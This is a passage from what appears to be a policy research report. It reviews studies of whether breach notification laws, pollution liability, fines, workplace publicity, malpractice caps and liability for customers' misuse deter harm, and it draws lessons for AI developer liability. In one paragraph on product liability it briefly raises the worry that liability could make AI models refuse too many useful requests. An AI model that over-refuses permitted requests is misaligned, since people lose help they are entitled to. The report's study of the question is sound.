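Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, repeated the analysis for 2005 to 2010 and found a similar fall of about 5%. When they extended the period to 2019, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the laws did little to reduce the misuse of data in the long term.

Their numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The estimate for the longer period is still a fall of about 3%, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 2%, which includes the 6% fall that Romanosky and colleagues found. Vaaler and Greenwood also tracked identity theft by the number of years since each state's law. Four years after a law, the number of thefts was about 22% lower than around the time the law passed. The estimates for later years are just as large, but much less certain.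 But thefts also seem to have been unusually high two years before the laws, so part of the fall may have begun before the laws passed.

The average may also hide differences between laws. State laws differ on when a company has to notify people, which authorities it must tell and who can punish it if it doesn't. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes an article in which Kesari studied these differences using identity theft reports since 2000. According to Vaaler and Greenwood, Kesari found that the effects varied widely, with identity theft falling after some laws and rising after others. In a separate study, Kesari found that medical identity theft fell in California after the state revised its law in 2016.

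### Counting breaches

Vaaler and Greenwood mainly asked whether the laws reduced breaches themselves. They used a database from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California nonprofit that collects reports from government agencies and the news media. For each state and the District of Columbia, they counted the breaches and exposed records each year from 2005 to 2019. Neither number fell significantly after a state passed a law. This was true of both outside hacks and employees' mistakes, and also of laws with a private right of action.

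Vaaler and Greenwood's standard errors are too large to rule out effects that matter, although they call their results "precisely estimated nulls". They estimate that the number of breaches fell by about 4%, but the margin of error runs from a 24% fall to a 21% rise. For laws that let people sue, it runs from a fall of about 40% to more than a doubling. The study could easily have missed a one-fifth reduction in breaches, which would be a great success for any law.

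The results for exposed records are even less precise, because one enormous breach can dominate a state's total for the year. Vaaler and Greenwood treat any effect smaller than 36% of a standard deviation as too small to be meaningful, so a law that reduced the number of exposed records by 80% would count as having no meaningful effect.

Kim, Wang and Wu reached the opposite conclusion in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*. They followed individual companies as states adopted their laws and found that companies had significantly fewer breaches afterwards. The fall was larger among companies that relied more on sensitive customer data. Companies covered by the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. These changes make the result more believable because they are plausible ways for the laws to have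 prevented breaches.

*Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest effect. The study used data from 2005 to 2016 on 4,622 organisations that had already had a breach, and compared how often each had another before and after its state's law changed. Its headline result is that a private right of action, which lets individuals sue, reduced later breaches by up to 50%. Exempting companies from breach notification in certain cases, such as when the lost data was encrypted, had no clear effect in the main model.

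The 50% figure is hard to accept. Buckman and colleagues get it by dividing an estimated fall of 0.054 breaches a year by 0.108, which they describe as the average number of later breaches. But 0.108 is what their model predicts for an organisation in a state with none of the legal provisions they studied. The average in their data is 0.036, and a fall of 0.054 from that average would leave a negative number of breaches. When they allow for a general trend over time, the estimated fall is 0.039, which is still larger than the average.

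The way the study's data were built may have contributed to this. Most organisations enter the data the year after their first breach, and one enters in the same year only if it had a second breach that year. The earliest observations therefore contain too many repeat breaches, and the breach rate tends to fall afterwards regardless of the law. If a state adopts a private right of action during that time, the fall can be mistaken for an effect of the law. Larger sanctions may still have made these organisations more careful, but the study gives little idea by how much.

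### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers measured | Period or comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murciano-Goroff | Age of server software on about 15,000 websites of local businesses | 2000–2005, California against other states | Software 1.7% to 2.7% newer |
| Romanosky and colleagues | Identity theft complaints by state | 2002–2009 | About 6% less identity theft caused by breaches |
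| Vaaler and Greenwood | Reported breaches and exposed records by state | 2005–2019 | No significant fall |
| Kim, Wang and Wu | Breaches at individual companies | Before and after states adopted laws | Significant fall |
| Buckman and colleagues | Repeat breaches at 4,622 organisations | 2005–2016, as state laws changed | Up to 50% fewer where people could sue |

Changes in reporting probably explain part of the disagreement. Guo and Fluharty (2024) found in *Mandatory Disclosure of Negative Events and Auditor Behavior* that notification laws led companies to disclose more incidents, which can hide a fall in real breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood think it very unlikely that the two effects would cancel out exactly, but their margins of error are so wide that the effects would only have to cancel out roughly.

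Bisogni and colleagues estimated how much reporting depends on the details of the law. In 2014 and 2015, states where the attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) published companies' notices had 43% more known breaches than otherwise similar states. Requiring companies to notify credit agencies of breaches raised the number by 34%. If every state had done both, and none had excused companies that judged a breach harmless, about 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015 instead of 781. Bisogni and colleagues assumed that companies in the same industry are equally likely to have a breach in every state, so their method can't detect differences in security. Still, the differences in reporting are much larger than most plausible improvements in security.

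The databases are also incomplete. For 2014, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse listed 330 breaches, while the Identity Theft Resource Center listed 783. Vaaler and Greenwood repeated their analysis without the breaches recorded from attorneys general, and looked separately at health breaches, which companies mostly report to the federal government. They found no significant effect in either analysis. That makes it less likely that new state websites hid a large improvement, but a notification law can also bring more breaches to light through customers and the press, which could hide an improvement too.

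Kim, Wang and Wu found that known breaches fell at the companies they studied, even though more reporting should have raised the number. This makes their result look stronger.

The studies also cover different companies. In Buckman and colleagues' data, about 92% of the breaches happened at small and medium-sized businesses or local organisations such as hospitals and schools. Murciano-Goroff found the largest improvement at companies with more than 250 employees. If large companies responded to the laws and small ones mostly didn't, the improvement would barely show in a state's total but could show in a study of individual companies. Organisations that have already had a breach may also respond differently. Buckman and colleagues cite an estimate that a second breach costs nearly $10 million on average, compared with $4 million for the first.

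National companies may have improved their security in every state once California's law took effect in 2003, but the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's data begin only in 2005. If the first law had the biggest effect, studies based on those data would miss most of it and find little difference when other states passed their own laws.

Together, the studies suggest that notification laws improved security somewhat, perhaps mainly at larger companies. Kim, Wang and Wu's study is the best evidence for a substantial effect, and there is no good evidence that the laws cut breaches by half. Vaaler and Greenwood's data show no clear fall in breaches, but this is only weak evidence against liability, because the laws didn't raise the expected sanction very much. Legislators expected much of the punishment to come from customers, but Hydari and colleagues found no evidence that a large breach at an American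 retailer reduced its revenue.

### What companies did after an attack

Companies respond more clearly when they are attacked themselves. The studies below compare companies that were attacked with companies that weren't, so they don't separate the effect of a lawsuit or fine from the attack's other effects. For example, managers may have learned from the attack that their defences were poor.

The best information about safeguards comes from Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*. They matched each of 102 American organisations that disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 to one in the same industry with a similar number of employees and no known attack. A commercial database listed the security products each organisation had installed in 2018 and 2022. The two groups looked almost identical in 2018.

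By 2022 both groups had more protection, but the attacked organisations had added a wider range. American government guidance divides security into five functions, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them. The attacked organisations increased their coverage from an average of 1.54 functions to 2.42, while the others went from 1.51 to 1.93. The researchers consider four types of product most important: firewalls, login controls, protection for individual computers, and systems that collect and analyse security alerts. The attacked organisations went from an average of 1.31 of these to 1.91, while the others stayed at about 1.4.

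Hajizada and colleagues estimated the following differences between the two groups' changes:

| What they counted | Extra increase after an attack | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Security functions, out of 5 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Core types of product, out of 4 | 0.64 | Yes |
| All types of product, out of 12 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Individual security products | 1.51 | No |

Despite the last result, the attacked organisations may have bought extra products. The estimate is an increase of 1.5 products, with a margin of error from a decrease of about 0.3 to an increase of about 3.3. The researchers think the number of products matters less, because a company with three firewalls may be no safer than a company with one.

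Even after an attack, the average organisation covered fewer than half of the five functions, although the database may miss some products. The study didn't measure whether the new products worked, but Hajizada and colleagues cite research by Gandal and others, who found that companies that installed security products before an incident were less likely to have a breach. The purchases therefore probably did some good. Ransomware is a special case, because companies have a strong reason to prevent it even without liability.

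In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used online job advertisements to study how companies hired after breaches of customer data. After a breach, companies became about two percentage points more likely to advertise cybersecurity jobs, and the effect was strongest three months after the announcement. Many of the new jobs involved detecting and analysing threats. Breaches of paper records had no such effect, which suggests that companies were responding to the weakness in their computer systems.

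The same companies became about two percentage points more likely to advertise legal and public relations jobs. Bana and colleagues compared this hiring with security hiring within each company and found that security hiring increased more. The increase in security hiring was clear at private companies but less clear at listed companies, which also increased their legal and public relations hiring more than private companies did.

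Public attention seems to have affected whom companies tried to hire after a breach. When a breach led to a sharp rise in news coverage and online searches, companies shifted their job advertisements towards security and away from legal and public relations roles. Of the results on how companies respond to an attack, this comes closest to showing that a larger sanction leads to better precautions. But the most publicised breaches were probably also among the worst, so those companies may have had more to fix. The advertisements also don't show whether companies filled the jobs, or whether the people they hired prevented any breaches.

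Spending has followed a similar pattern. Hajizada and colleagues describe research that found companies invested more in security after a breach if the breach cost them more or if someone outside the company had detected it. Wang and others found that breached companies spent more on IT overall but started fewer new IT projects. A larger IT budget isn't evidence that a company became safer, since it includes the cost of repairing the damage.

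### Fines and security orders

There is much less research on fines. Notification laws fine companies for failing to notify people, and some of these fines are tiny for a large company. Romanosky and colleagues list maximum fines of $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas, $25,000 in Connecticut and Idaho, and $500,000 in Florida, though many other states set no maximum.

Murciano-Goroff describes a study by Sullivan and Maniff, which found that state laws with a cap on fines reduced identity theft more than laws without one. One possible reason is that companies facing smaller fines tell their customers about breaches sooner. But a cap could also give companies less reason to prevent breaches. Bisogni and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of known breaches between states with and without a cap.

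The studies above don't test the fines that people usually have in mind, such as those under the GDPR or HIPAA. None compares the later security of companies that paid such a fine with that of similar companies that didn't. Vaaler and Greenwood report that many legal scholars think penalties from regulators such as the FTC are too small to make companies invest much more in protecting data. That view fits how rare and small the fines have been, but it is a judgement about incentives, not a measurement of what fined companies did.

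The GDPR would be difficult to study with the methods used on American laws. It took effect across the European Union in May 2018, so researchers can't compare member states that had adopted it with those that hadn't yet. It also introduced a general duty to report breaches along with much larger fines, so a rise in known breaches could mean only that companies were reporting more of them. There is little earlier European data to check this. In 2017, Bisogni and colleagues wrote that researchers knew much less about breaches in Europe than in the United States.

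Breaches at American hospitals and clinics go into a federal database. Vaaler and Greenwood used it to test state notification laws, but they didn't compare organisations that federal regulators had penalised with those they hadn't. Bisogni and colleagues estimate that medical organisations have about nine times as many reported breaches per organisation as retailers and other ordinary businesses. Federal rules also make medical organisations report more of their breaches, so this difference doesn't show that federal penalties fail.

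The FTC can demand money from a company, and it can also order the company to set up a security programme. The company must then take precautions whether or not they save it money. Because such an order combines punishment with regulation, an improvement in security afterwards wouldn't show that the threat of financial penalties had worked.

Checking whether companies had fewer breaches after a fine or an order would be misleading. Suppose every company has a 10% chance of a breach each year, and a regulator fines 100 companies that had one this year. About 10 of them will have another breach next year even if the fines change nothing. Breaches in the group would fall by about 90%, and the regulator could easily attribute the fall to the fines. A better study would compare those companies with others that had similar breaches but escaped a fine for an unrelated reason, such as a staff shortage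 at the regulator.

### Satisfying the law without preventing breaches

Some companies have responded to a law's specific terms. Many states excuse a company from notifying anyone if the lost data was encrypted, so a thief can't read it without a key. Murciano-Goroff describes a study by Miller and Tucker, which found that hospitals in states with notification laws encrypted more of their data, and that the laws encouraged encryption where they contained this exemption.

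Encryption limits the harm from a breach more than it prevents one. It is especially useful if someone steals a laptop, but it does little against an intruder who logs in with an employee's password. A company that encrypts its data to qualify for the exemption gets no further legal benefit from fixing its servers, and Buckman and colleagues warn that it may see little value in improving its security further. A safe harbour for AI developers could have the same effect if it listed particular tests.

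Another common exemption lets a company stay silent if it decides that a breach is unlikely to harm anyone. States with this rule had 21% fewer known breaches, according to Bisogni and colleagues. Some of the unreported breaches were probably harmless, and customers may ignore warnings if they get too many. But the company makes the decision itself, and it saves money and avoids embarrassment by concluding that nobody is at risk.

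Companies can also buy security mainly for show. Bana and colleagues compare this to putting an alarm company's sticker on a house without installing the alarm. They cite research by Angst and others that found security investments made for show were less effective at preventing breaches. A study of spending would not distinguish these investments from ones made to prevent breaches.

Kwon and Johnson studied healthcare organisations and found that security investments made before a breach prevented more failures and were more cost-effective than those made in response to one. If companies mostly wait for a breach before investing, the extra products and staff that Hajizada, Bana and their colleagues found may be an expensive way to become safer, and they come too late for the people whose data has already leaked.

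## What happened in pollution, medicine and workplaces when liability or fines changed

Deterrence is hard to detect in data security because the sanctions have been small and nobody can count breaches reliably. It is easier to detect in some other industries. Factories report how much waste they bury, employers record injuries, and courts and legislatures have sometimes suddenly changed what companies owe, for some companies but not others. Polluters and employers have mostly responded to these changes. In medicine, the results are as mixed as for data breaches.

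### Polluters who could leave the bill to someone else

In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which makes companies pay to clean up toxic sites even after the sites have closed. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average, which can bankrupt the company responsible. If that company is a subsidiary, its parent may have to pay the rest.

Until 1998, whether a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. Federal appeals courts in some regions made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to, while courts elsewhere rarely did. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent has to pay only if it ran the polluting site itself or abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud.

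The ruling reduced parent companies' liability for about half of the plants and changed little for the rest. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups from 1994 to 2003. Plants whose parent companies gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground. They cut back by 15% to 17% on equipment and process changes that would have reduced waste, while their production did not increase.

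Other explanations don't fit the evidence very well. Plants without a parent company had nothing to gain from the ruling, and their emissions didn't rise. The increase came mainly from subsidiaries in poor financial health, whose parents were the most likely to have to pay. Investors seem to have understood that parent companies stood to gain, because shares in the most affected parents rose about 1% in the days after the Supreme Court heard the arguments, though the decision itself didn't move their price.

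The study's main weakness is its data. Plants report their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the records show no ground emissions, so the result depends on a minority of plants. Lying is probably a smaller problem, since the government punishes plants for false reports to this database but not for high emissions.

Akey and Appel's estimate of a 5% to 9% increase measures only the effect of removing the parent's liability. Subsidiaries still had to pay for clean-ups out of their own assets, and separate rules on hazardous waste still applied to working plants, so the increase may look small next to a $43 million bill.

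A 2008 court decision involving Apex Oil had the opposite effect. It made certain clean-up duties harder to escape through bankruptcy, which left lenders with more of the cost. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that lenders then charged the affected companies more, and that the affected companies close to bankruptcy polluted less. The theory of judgment-proof companies predicts both this fall in pollution and the rise that occurred when a court let a solvent payer off.

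### Making small oil producers find a guarantor

Texas tried to solve the same problem with a rule. Oil producers are supposed to plug wells they have finished using. Plugging a well typically costs between $22,000 and $180,000, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. A fifth of Texas producers earned less than about $27,000 a year. A company that small could go out of business and leave the state to deal with its open wells.

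A 2001 Texas law made every producer buy a bond, a promise from a private insurer to pay if the producer didn't. Insurers charged more for producers with few assets or a bad safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the fact that producers had to comply at different times, each when it next renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't put off complying by choosing a later one.

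Boomhower estimated that the share of companies leaving the industry rose from about 10% to 16% a year. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left in the first year of the requirement, compared with 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7% left in each year. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by companies going out of business fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23%.

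The figures on wells and violations compare the periods before and after the change, so something else that happened in Texas at the time could have contributed. However, the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water-protection rules fell only among small drillers. Violations didn't change among large drillers, which could already pay for the damage they did. A general improvement in drilling would probably have reduced violations in both groups.

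Greater care only partly explains this. Many small companies produced less, and those with the worst records left, so larger companies with better records took over most of their production. Some high-cost production stopped. Boomhower thinks this production may have cost society more than it was worth, in which case stopping it was a benefit.

The guarantee also has to be big enough. Ho et al., in *Managing Environmental Liability*, compared the bonds that 13 states required with the cost of plugging abandoned wells. In 11 of those states, the bonds were too small to cover the average cost. Companies can also sell their liabilities. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells with low revenue tend to pass to companies with low revenue. The wells still produce about as much as similar wells, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

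### How a fine affects the neighbours

Paper mills provide some of the best evidence on fines. American regulators limit the pollutants in a mill's wastewater, and large mills must report their discharges every month. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 of these mills from 1988 to 1996. Inspectors visited each mill about once a year. In an average month, just over 2% of mills broke their limits, but regulators fined few of them. 15 of the 23 authorities in the study never fined a mill for these pollutants.

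When a regulator fined a mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds over the following year. At the average rate, a state with 20 mills would have about five violations a year, so one fine would prevent about three. Most of the reduction came from mills that hadn't been fined. The fine's deterrent effect on all mills in the state reduced violations by about 64%, and adding any extra effect on the fined mill raised the total only to 67%. The statewide deterrent effect fell to about 27% in the second year.

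Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, even though regulators used them more widely than fines. The size of a fine mattered less than whether there was one, since raising it by 10% reduced violations by only about another 1%. Managers seem to have been learning from the fines whether their regulator was willing to fine anyone.

Someone who compared the fined mills with others in the same state would have found almost no difference and might have concluded that fines don't work. If companies react to data security fines as the mills did, comparing companies fined under the GDPR with similar companies that weren't fined would miss most of the effect. Researchers would need to compare places or periods with different amounts of enforcement.

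The two-thirds figure may be too high. Regulators fine mills after violations, so some of the later fall in violations could be a return to normal levels. A regulator that starts fining mills may also become stricter in other ways. Mills also report their own pollution, so they might hide violations after a neighbour is fined. Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this, as mills reported about the same compliance whether or not an inspector was there.

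### Publicity and inspections at work

In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers that broke its rules. OSHA issued them for fines of at least $40,000 and sent them to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except for the publicity. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to measure the effect of the publicity.

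After a press release, other workplaces followed safety rules more closely and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. That number depends on the effect of an ordinary inspection, which is also uncertain. The results apply most directly to fines near the $40,000 cutoff, and publicity about a much worse case might have a different effect.

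News of Home Depot's data breach had no measurable effect on where people shopped, but Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried about how their workers would react to bad publicity, rather than their customers. Workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby have a strong personal interest in safety, and can complain, organise or quit if their own employer is no better. The American Economic Association notes that the decline of unions and local news might weaken the effect of such news.

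Ordinary inspections also make workplaces safer. California chooses some workplaces for inspection at random, which allows an unusually clean test of whether inspections work. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have visited but didn't. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no harm to jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings.

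Because the workplaces were selected at random, inspectors weren't simply visiting those that were about to improve anyway. But the study can't separate the effect of the threat of a fine from that of the inspection itself. An employer may fit a missing guard to a machine simply because an inspector pointed out the danger.

### Doctors and damage caps

Researchers disagree about whether malpractice lawsuits make patients safer, even though medicine looks like a good setting for liability. Hospitals keep detailed records, patients usually know who treated them, and hospitals can generally afford to pay damages.

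Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages that patients could win for losses such as pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries and complications in hospitals were more common after the caps. In an earlier version, described by Public Citizen, they compared the five states with others that hadn't made the change. Five states are a small sample, and all acted within three years, so some other change in their hospitals during that period could explain the increase.

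Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no sign that care got worse after states capped malpractice damages. They did find some evidence that care improved when state law began to require a higher clinical standard. This may be because a new standard also gives doctors something specific to do, while a cap changes only how much is paid for a mistake. If so, courts may influence behaviour more by defining good practice than by raising awards.

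Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of malpractice liability in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* and found that most showed no link with the quality of care. In one group of 12 studies, which used measures such as patient safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no association and five found one in at least some of their analyses. They concluded that more liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

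*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, warned that the review may have been biased towards finding no effect. The review pooled changes in the law, some of them minor, with other measures of liability, such as the number of claims or the price of insurance. The number of claims is particularly hard to interpret, because bad care also causes claims. If lawsuits make hospitals more careful but careless hospitals attract more lawsuits, a researcher comparing hospitals might find no relationship between lawsuits and safety.

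According to the editorial, doctors also tend to know little about malpractice law and don't respond to real differences in their risk of being sued. A doctor who hasn't heard of a damage cap won't become less careful because of it. Texas oil producers, by contrast, had to find an insurer and pay its price to renew their licences, so they all learned about the new rule.

Zabinski and Black tested a clear change in the law, so their result deserves more weight than a single comparison of claims or premiums. But Frakes and Jena also studied caps and found no effect, which suggests that any effect is small or depends on how researchers measure quality. The evidence on whether lawsuits make drivers safer is also mixed after nearly a dozen attempts to measure it, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

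### Fewer new products

Some companies respond to liability by not making certain products. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied the polymers (plastics and similar materials) used in medical implants. American suppliers of these materials suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits over implants that other companies had made. Innovation in implants then fell sharply, but there was no significant fall in the suppliers' patents for new polymers.

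The companies that made implants therefore suffered more than the suppliers who faced the extra risk. A supplier can sell the same material to many industries, and implants may bring in too little money to justify the risk of even a few lawsuits. A developer of a general-purpose AI model is in a similar position. If it had to pay for every injury caused by a medical app built on its model, it might ban medical apps and lose little revenue. The app's maker would lose its business, and patients would lose whatever good the app did. The implant case is a precedent for Ramakrishnan's worry that liability would make models refuse too many useful requests.

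In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) studied lawsuits against the leading makers of medical devices. After a lawsuit, both the sued company and others selling the same type of device introduced fewer new products. They found no such fall for other types of device or in the companies' patent filings. This is somewhat reassuring for AI, because it suggests that lawsuits over one dangerous use might not affect most other uses.

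Neither result shows that patients were worse off. A count of patents or new products doesn't distinguish a valuable implant from one that would have injured people. Lawsuits also tend to follow the discovery of a fault, so some companies may have held back because they had learned the technology was less safe than they thought. Liability is partly meant to discourage products that do more harm than good, and these studies don't show how many of the missing products would have done so.

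### Fines alone and fines with inspections

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies of what stops companies from breaking the law and concluded that passing a law has a small deterrent effect. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined the results of 58 studies statistically. Punishment on its own had no significant effect on companies, and regulatory policies, such as inspections, had some effect but not consistently. Only combinations of several measures deterred companies reliably.

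The dramatic effect of fines on paper mills only seems to contradict this, because the fines were combined with monitoring. The mills already reported their pollution every month and were inspected every year. Without the reports, a regulator would have had trouble knowing whom to fine.

The 58 studies cover very different offences and provide only 80 estimates across four kinds of policy, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of punishment. The studies also don't show which combination of policies works best. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), a published response, points out that researchers still need to learn how to combine punishment with persuasion.

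A large sanction can fail to deter a company when outsiders know too little about what it is doing. The chemical company DuPont's pollution eventually cost it about $1 billion. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales used internal documents disclosed in court to work out why DuPont polluted anyway. They ruled out ignorance and bad management. Given a reasonable guess at the chance of getting caught, polluting was the profitable choice, even if preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health. Liability, regulation and reputation all failed to deter the company, partly because it controlled the information that courts, officials and the public needed.

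DuPont is a single case, and researchers know about it because the company eventually got caught, so it can't show how often companies make the same calculation. But it does show that even a $1 billion bill may not deter a company that thinks it will probably never have to pay.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

Liability and fines seem to work best when outsiders can see the harm, can tell who caused it, and act often enough for companies to expect a penalty. Somebody also has to be able to pay. In the successful cases, companies also knew how to reduce the harm. Mills knew how to treat wastewater, and drillers knew how to plug a well.

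This is only a pattern across a few industries, and nobody has tested the conditions one at a time. Results in medicine are mixed even though it meets several of the conditions, so they don't guarantee success. Still, the conditions make the data security results look less unusual. Companies in that field can often pay and know how to install an update, but victims rarely learn which company lost their data, and regulators rarely fine anyone.

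AI developers meet some of the conditions for some kinds of harm:

| Condition | Bad advice to a user | Crime committed with a model | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see the harm | Often | Yes, but often not that AI was involved | Yes |
| Victims can trace it to the developer | Usually, if they kept the conversation | Rarely | Perhaps |
| Penalties can be frequent | Yes, because cases recur | Only if investigators find the cases | No |
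| Somebody can pay | Large developers can | It depends on the loss | No |
| Companies know what would prevent it | Sometimes | Partly | Mostly not |

Frequent enforcement might be easier than it sounds for the most advanced models, because so few companies build them that each would hear about a fine on any of the others, as the paper mills did. But the mills started to relax in the second year, so one large fine every ten years would probably do less than regular smaller ones. Regulators would also need something like the mills' monthly reports. They can easily set a limit on the waste a mill puts in a river, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

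Publicity might work better on AI companies than it did on Home Depot, because AI companies depend on a small number of skilled researchers who could work for a competitor. If those researchers care about safety, their employers have a reason to avoid embarrassing them. But publicity would help only with problems the researchers consider serious, and Johnson's results come from workers worried about their own injuries, not harm to strangers.

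After a law passes, liability could also shift to companies less able to pay. A developer might put its riskiest product in a subsidiary with few assets, as the *Bestfoods* ruling encouraged polluters to do. Or it might publish a model for anyone to download. If the law held only the company running the model liable, the risk might then end up with small firms that couldn't pay, as happens with old oil wells.

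Compulsory insurance is the obvious response. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies this research to advanced AI, cites the Texas bonds as evidence that such insurance can improve safety. A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. In economic theory, which rule is better depends on whether a company has more control over the chance of an accident or over its severity. Either rule would be much harder to apply to an AI catastrophe than to an oil well. Texas insurers guaranteed a job with a known price, usually below $200,000 a well, and could look up how often each driller had broken the rules.

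## Whether liability for other people's misuse works

Most of the polluters and employers in those studies caused the harm themselves. Much of the worry about AI concerns what users will do with it, and liability for misuse would make a supplier pay for somebody else's act. Ball thinks that makes no sense. Bars, gun shops and banks have all had to pay for what customers or criminals did, and researchers have studied whether this made them more careful.

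### Bars and drunk drivers

In most American states, dram shop laws can make a bar liable if it serves someone who is underage or already drunk and that customer then hurts somebody. The precaution is simple, since the bar can refuse the next drink. Tracing the harm is harder, because even when police find out where a driver was drinking, as they often can, the victim also has to prove that the server knew, or should have known, that the driver was drunk.

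Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, in *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives*, reviewed 11 studies for the Task Force on Community Preventive Services, an independent American panel. Six of the studies looked at deaths in alcohol-related crashes, and all six found fewer deaths where bars were liable. The reductions ranged from 3.7% to 11.3%, with a median of 6.4%. About 13,000 Americans a year were dying in such crashes, so a 6.4% fall would mean about 830 fewer deaths a year. The percentage fall among bars' own customers must be larger, because many drunk drivers drink somewhere else. If bars had served half of the drivers, deaths involving their customers would have fallen by about 13%.

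The studies cover many of the same states and years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. States that make bars liable may also be getting tougher on drunk driving in other ways, and statistical models can only partly adjust for this.

Texas provides better evidence because we know when the change happened. In 1983 and 1984, families of people killed in alcohol-related crashes brought two lawsuits against Texas bars, and the general and trade press covered both. Single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve drunk drivers, fell by 6.6% after the first suit and by another 5.3% after the second, compared with the other 47 mainland states. The margins of error are wide, and either fall could have been less than 1%, but it would be quite a coincidence for crashes to fall after both suits.

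Every bar also risks a fine or the loss of its licence for serving drunk customers, but the authorities rarely enforce those laws. Rammohan and colleagues cite a survey in which servers were more careful where they felt threatened by lawsuits, while the level of enforcement made little difference. A serious crackdown may have more effect. *Enhanced Enforcement of Laws to Reduce Alcohol Overservice Among Licensed Establishments* (Tomedi, Roeber and colleagues, 2018) examines one in New Mexico. Among binge drinkers in bars and other licensed places, the share who had eight or more drinks fell from 42.1% to 22.6%. That share hardly changed among people drinking elsewhere, so a general change in drinking habits is an unlikely explanation.

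Much of the research on lawsuits predates the late 1990s, when states began capping damages and making illegal service harder to prove, so lawsuits may well have a smaller effect now.

### Gun shops and criminals

A gun shop can turn away a buyer who seems to be buying for someone who can't legally own a gun. If it makes the sale and the police later recover the gun, they can use the serial number to trace it to the shop. A bar's customer is much harder to trace back to the bar. The gun shop can still say that the buyer fooled it, though.

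In Chicago, Detroit and Gary, undercover police tried to make obviously suspicious purchases at gun shops they suspected of supplying criminals, and the cities sued. In *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, Webster and colleagues measured the flow of new guns to criminals by counting guns that police recovered soon after they were sold. The flow fell abruptly by 46% in Chicago and gradually in Detroit, but didn't change significantly in Gary. The stings also brought publicity and the threat of prosecution, so liability may have caused only part of the declines.

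After one Milwaukee dealer stopped selling small, cheap handguns, the flow of new trafficked guns to the city's criminals fell by 44%. This shows how much misuse a seller was able to prevent, but the dealer made the change voluntarily, so it doesn't show that liability would have made it do so. In 2005 Congress shielded gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, with exceptions for those that knowingly break sales laws.

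### Disputed withdrawals and counterfeit cards

*Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, compares how the United States and Britain handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without access to the bank's systems. According to Anderson, British banks grew careless and eventually suffered a wave of fraud, while American banks had less fraud even though they spent less on security.

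In both countries, banks controlled the cards, the machines and the records, and every disputed withdrawal came from a known account. The countries differed in who had to explain the withdrawal. Their banks also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't measure how much this rule mattered. But it suggests that a law making AI developers liable for misuse will do little if the victim has to prove what happened inside the developer's systems.

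In October 2015 the American card networks moved the cost of counterfeit cards used in shops to whichever party had not adopted chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic strips. If a criminal copied a chip card's strip and used the copy at a shop with no chip reader, the shop paid, but the bank paid if it had never issued a chip. The transaction record showed who was at fault, so nobody had to argue about reasonable care.

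Shops installed chip readers, and counterfeit fraud fell. Meanwhile, fraud grew online, where shops can't read the chip. Some of that growth would have happened anyway as shopping moved online, but criminals could clearly commit fraud there instead.

### Britain's refunds for tricked customers

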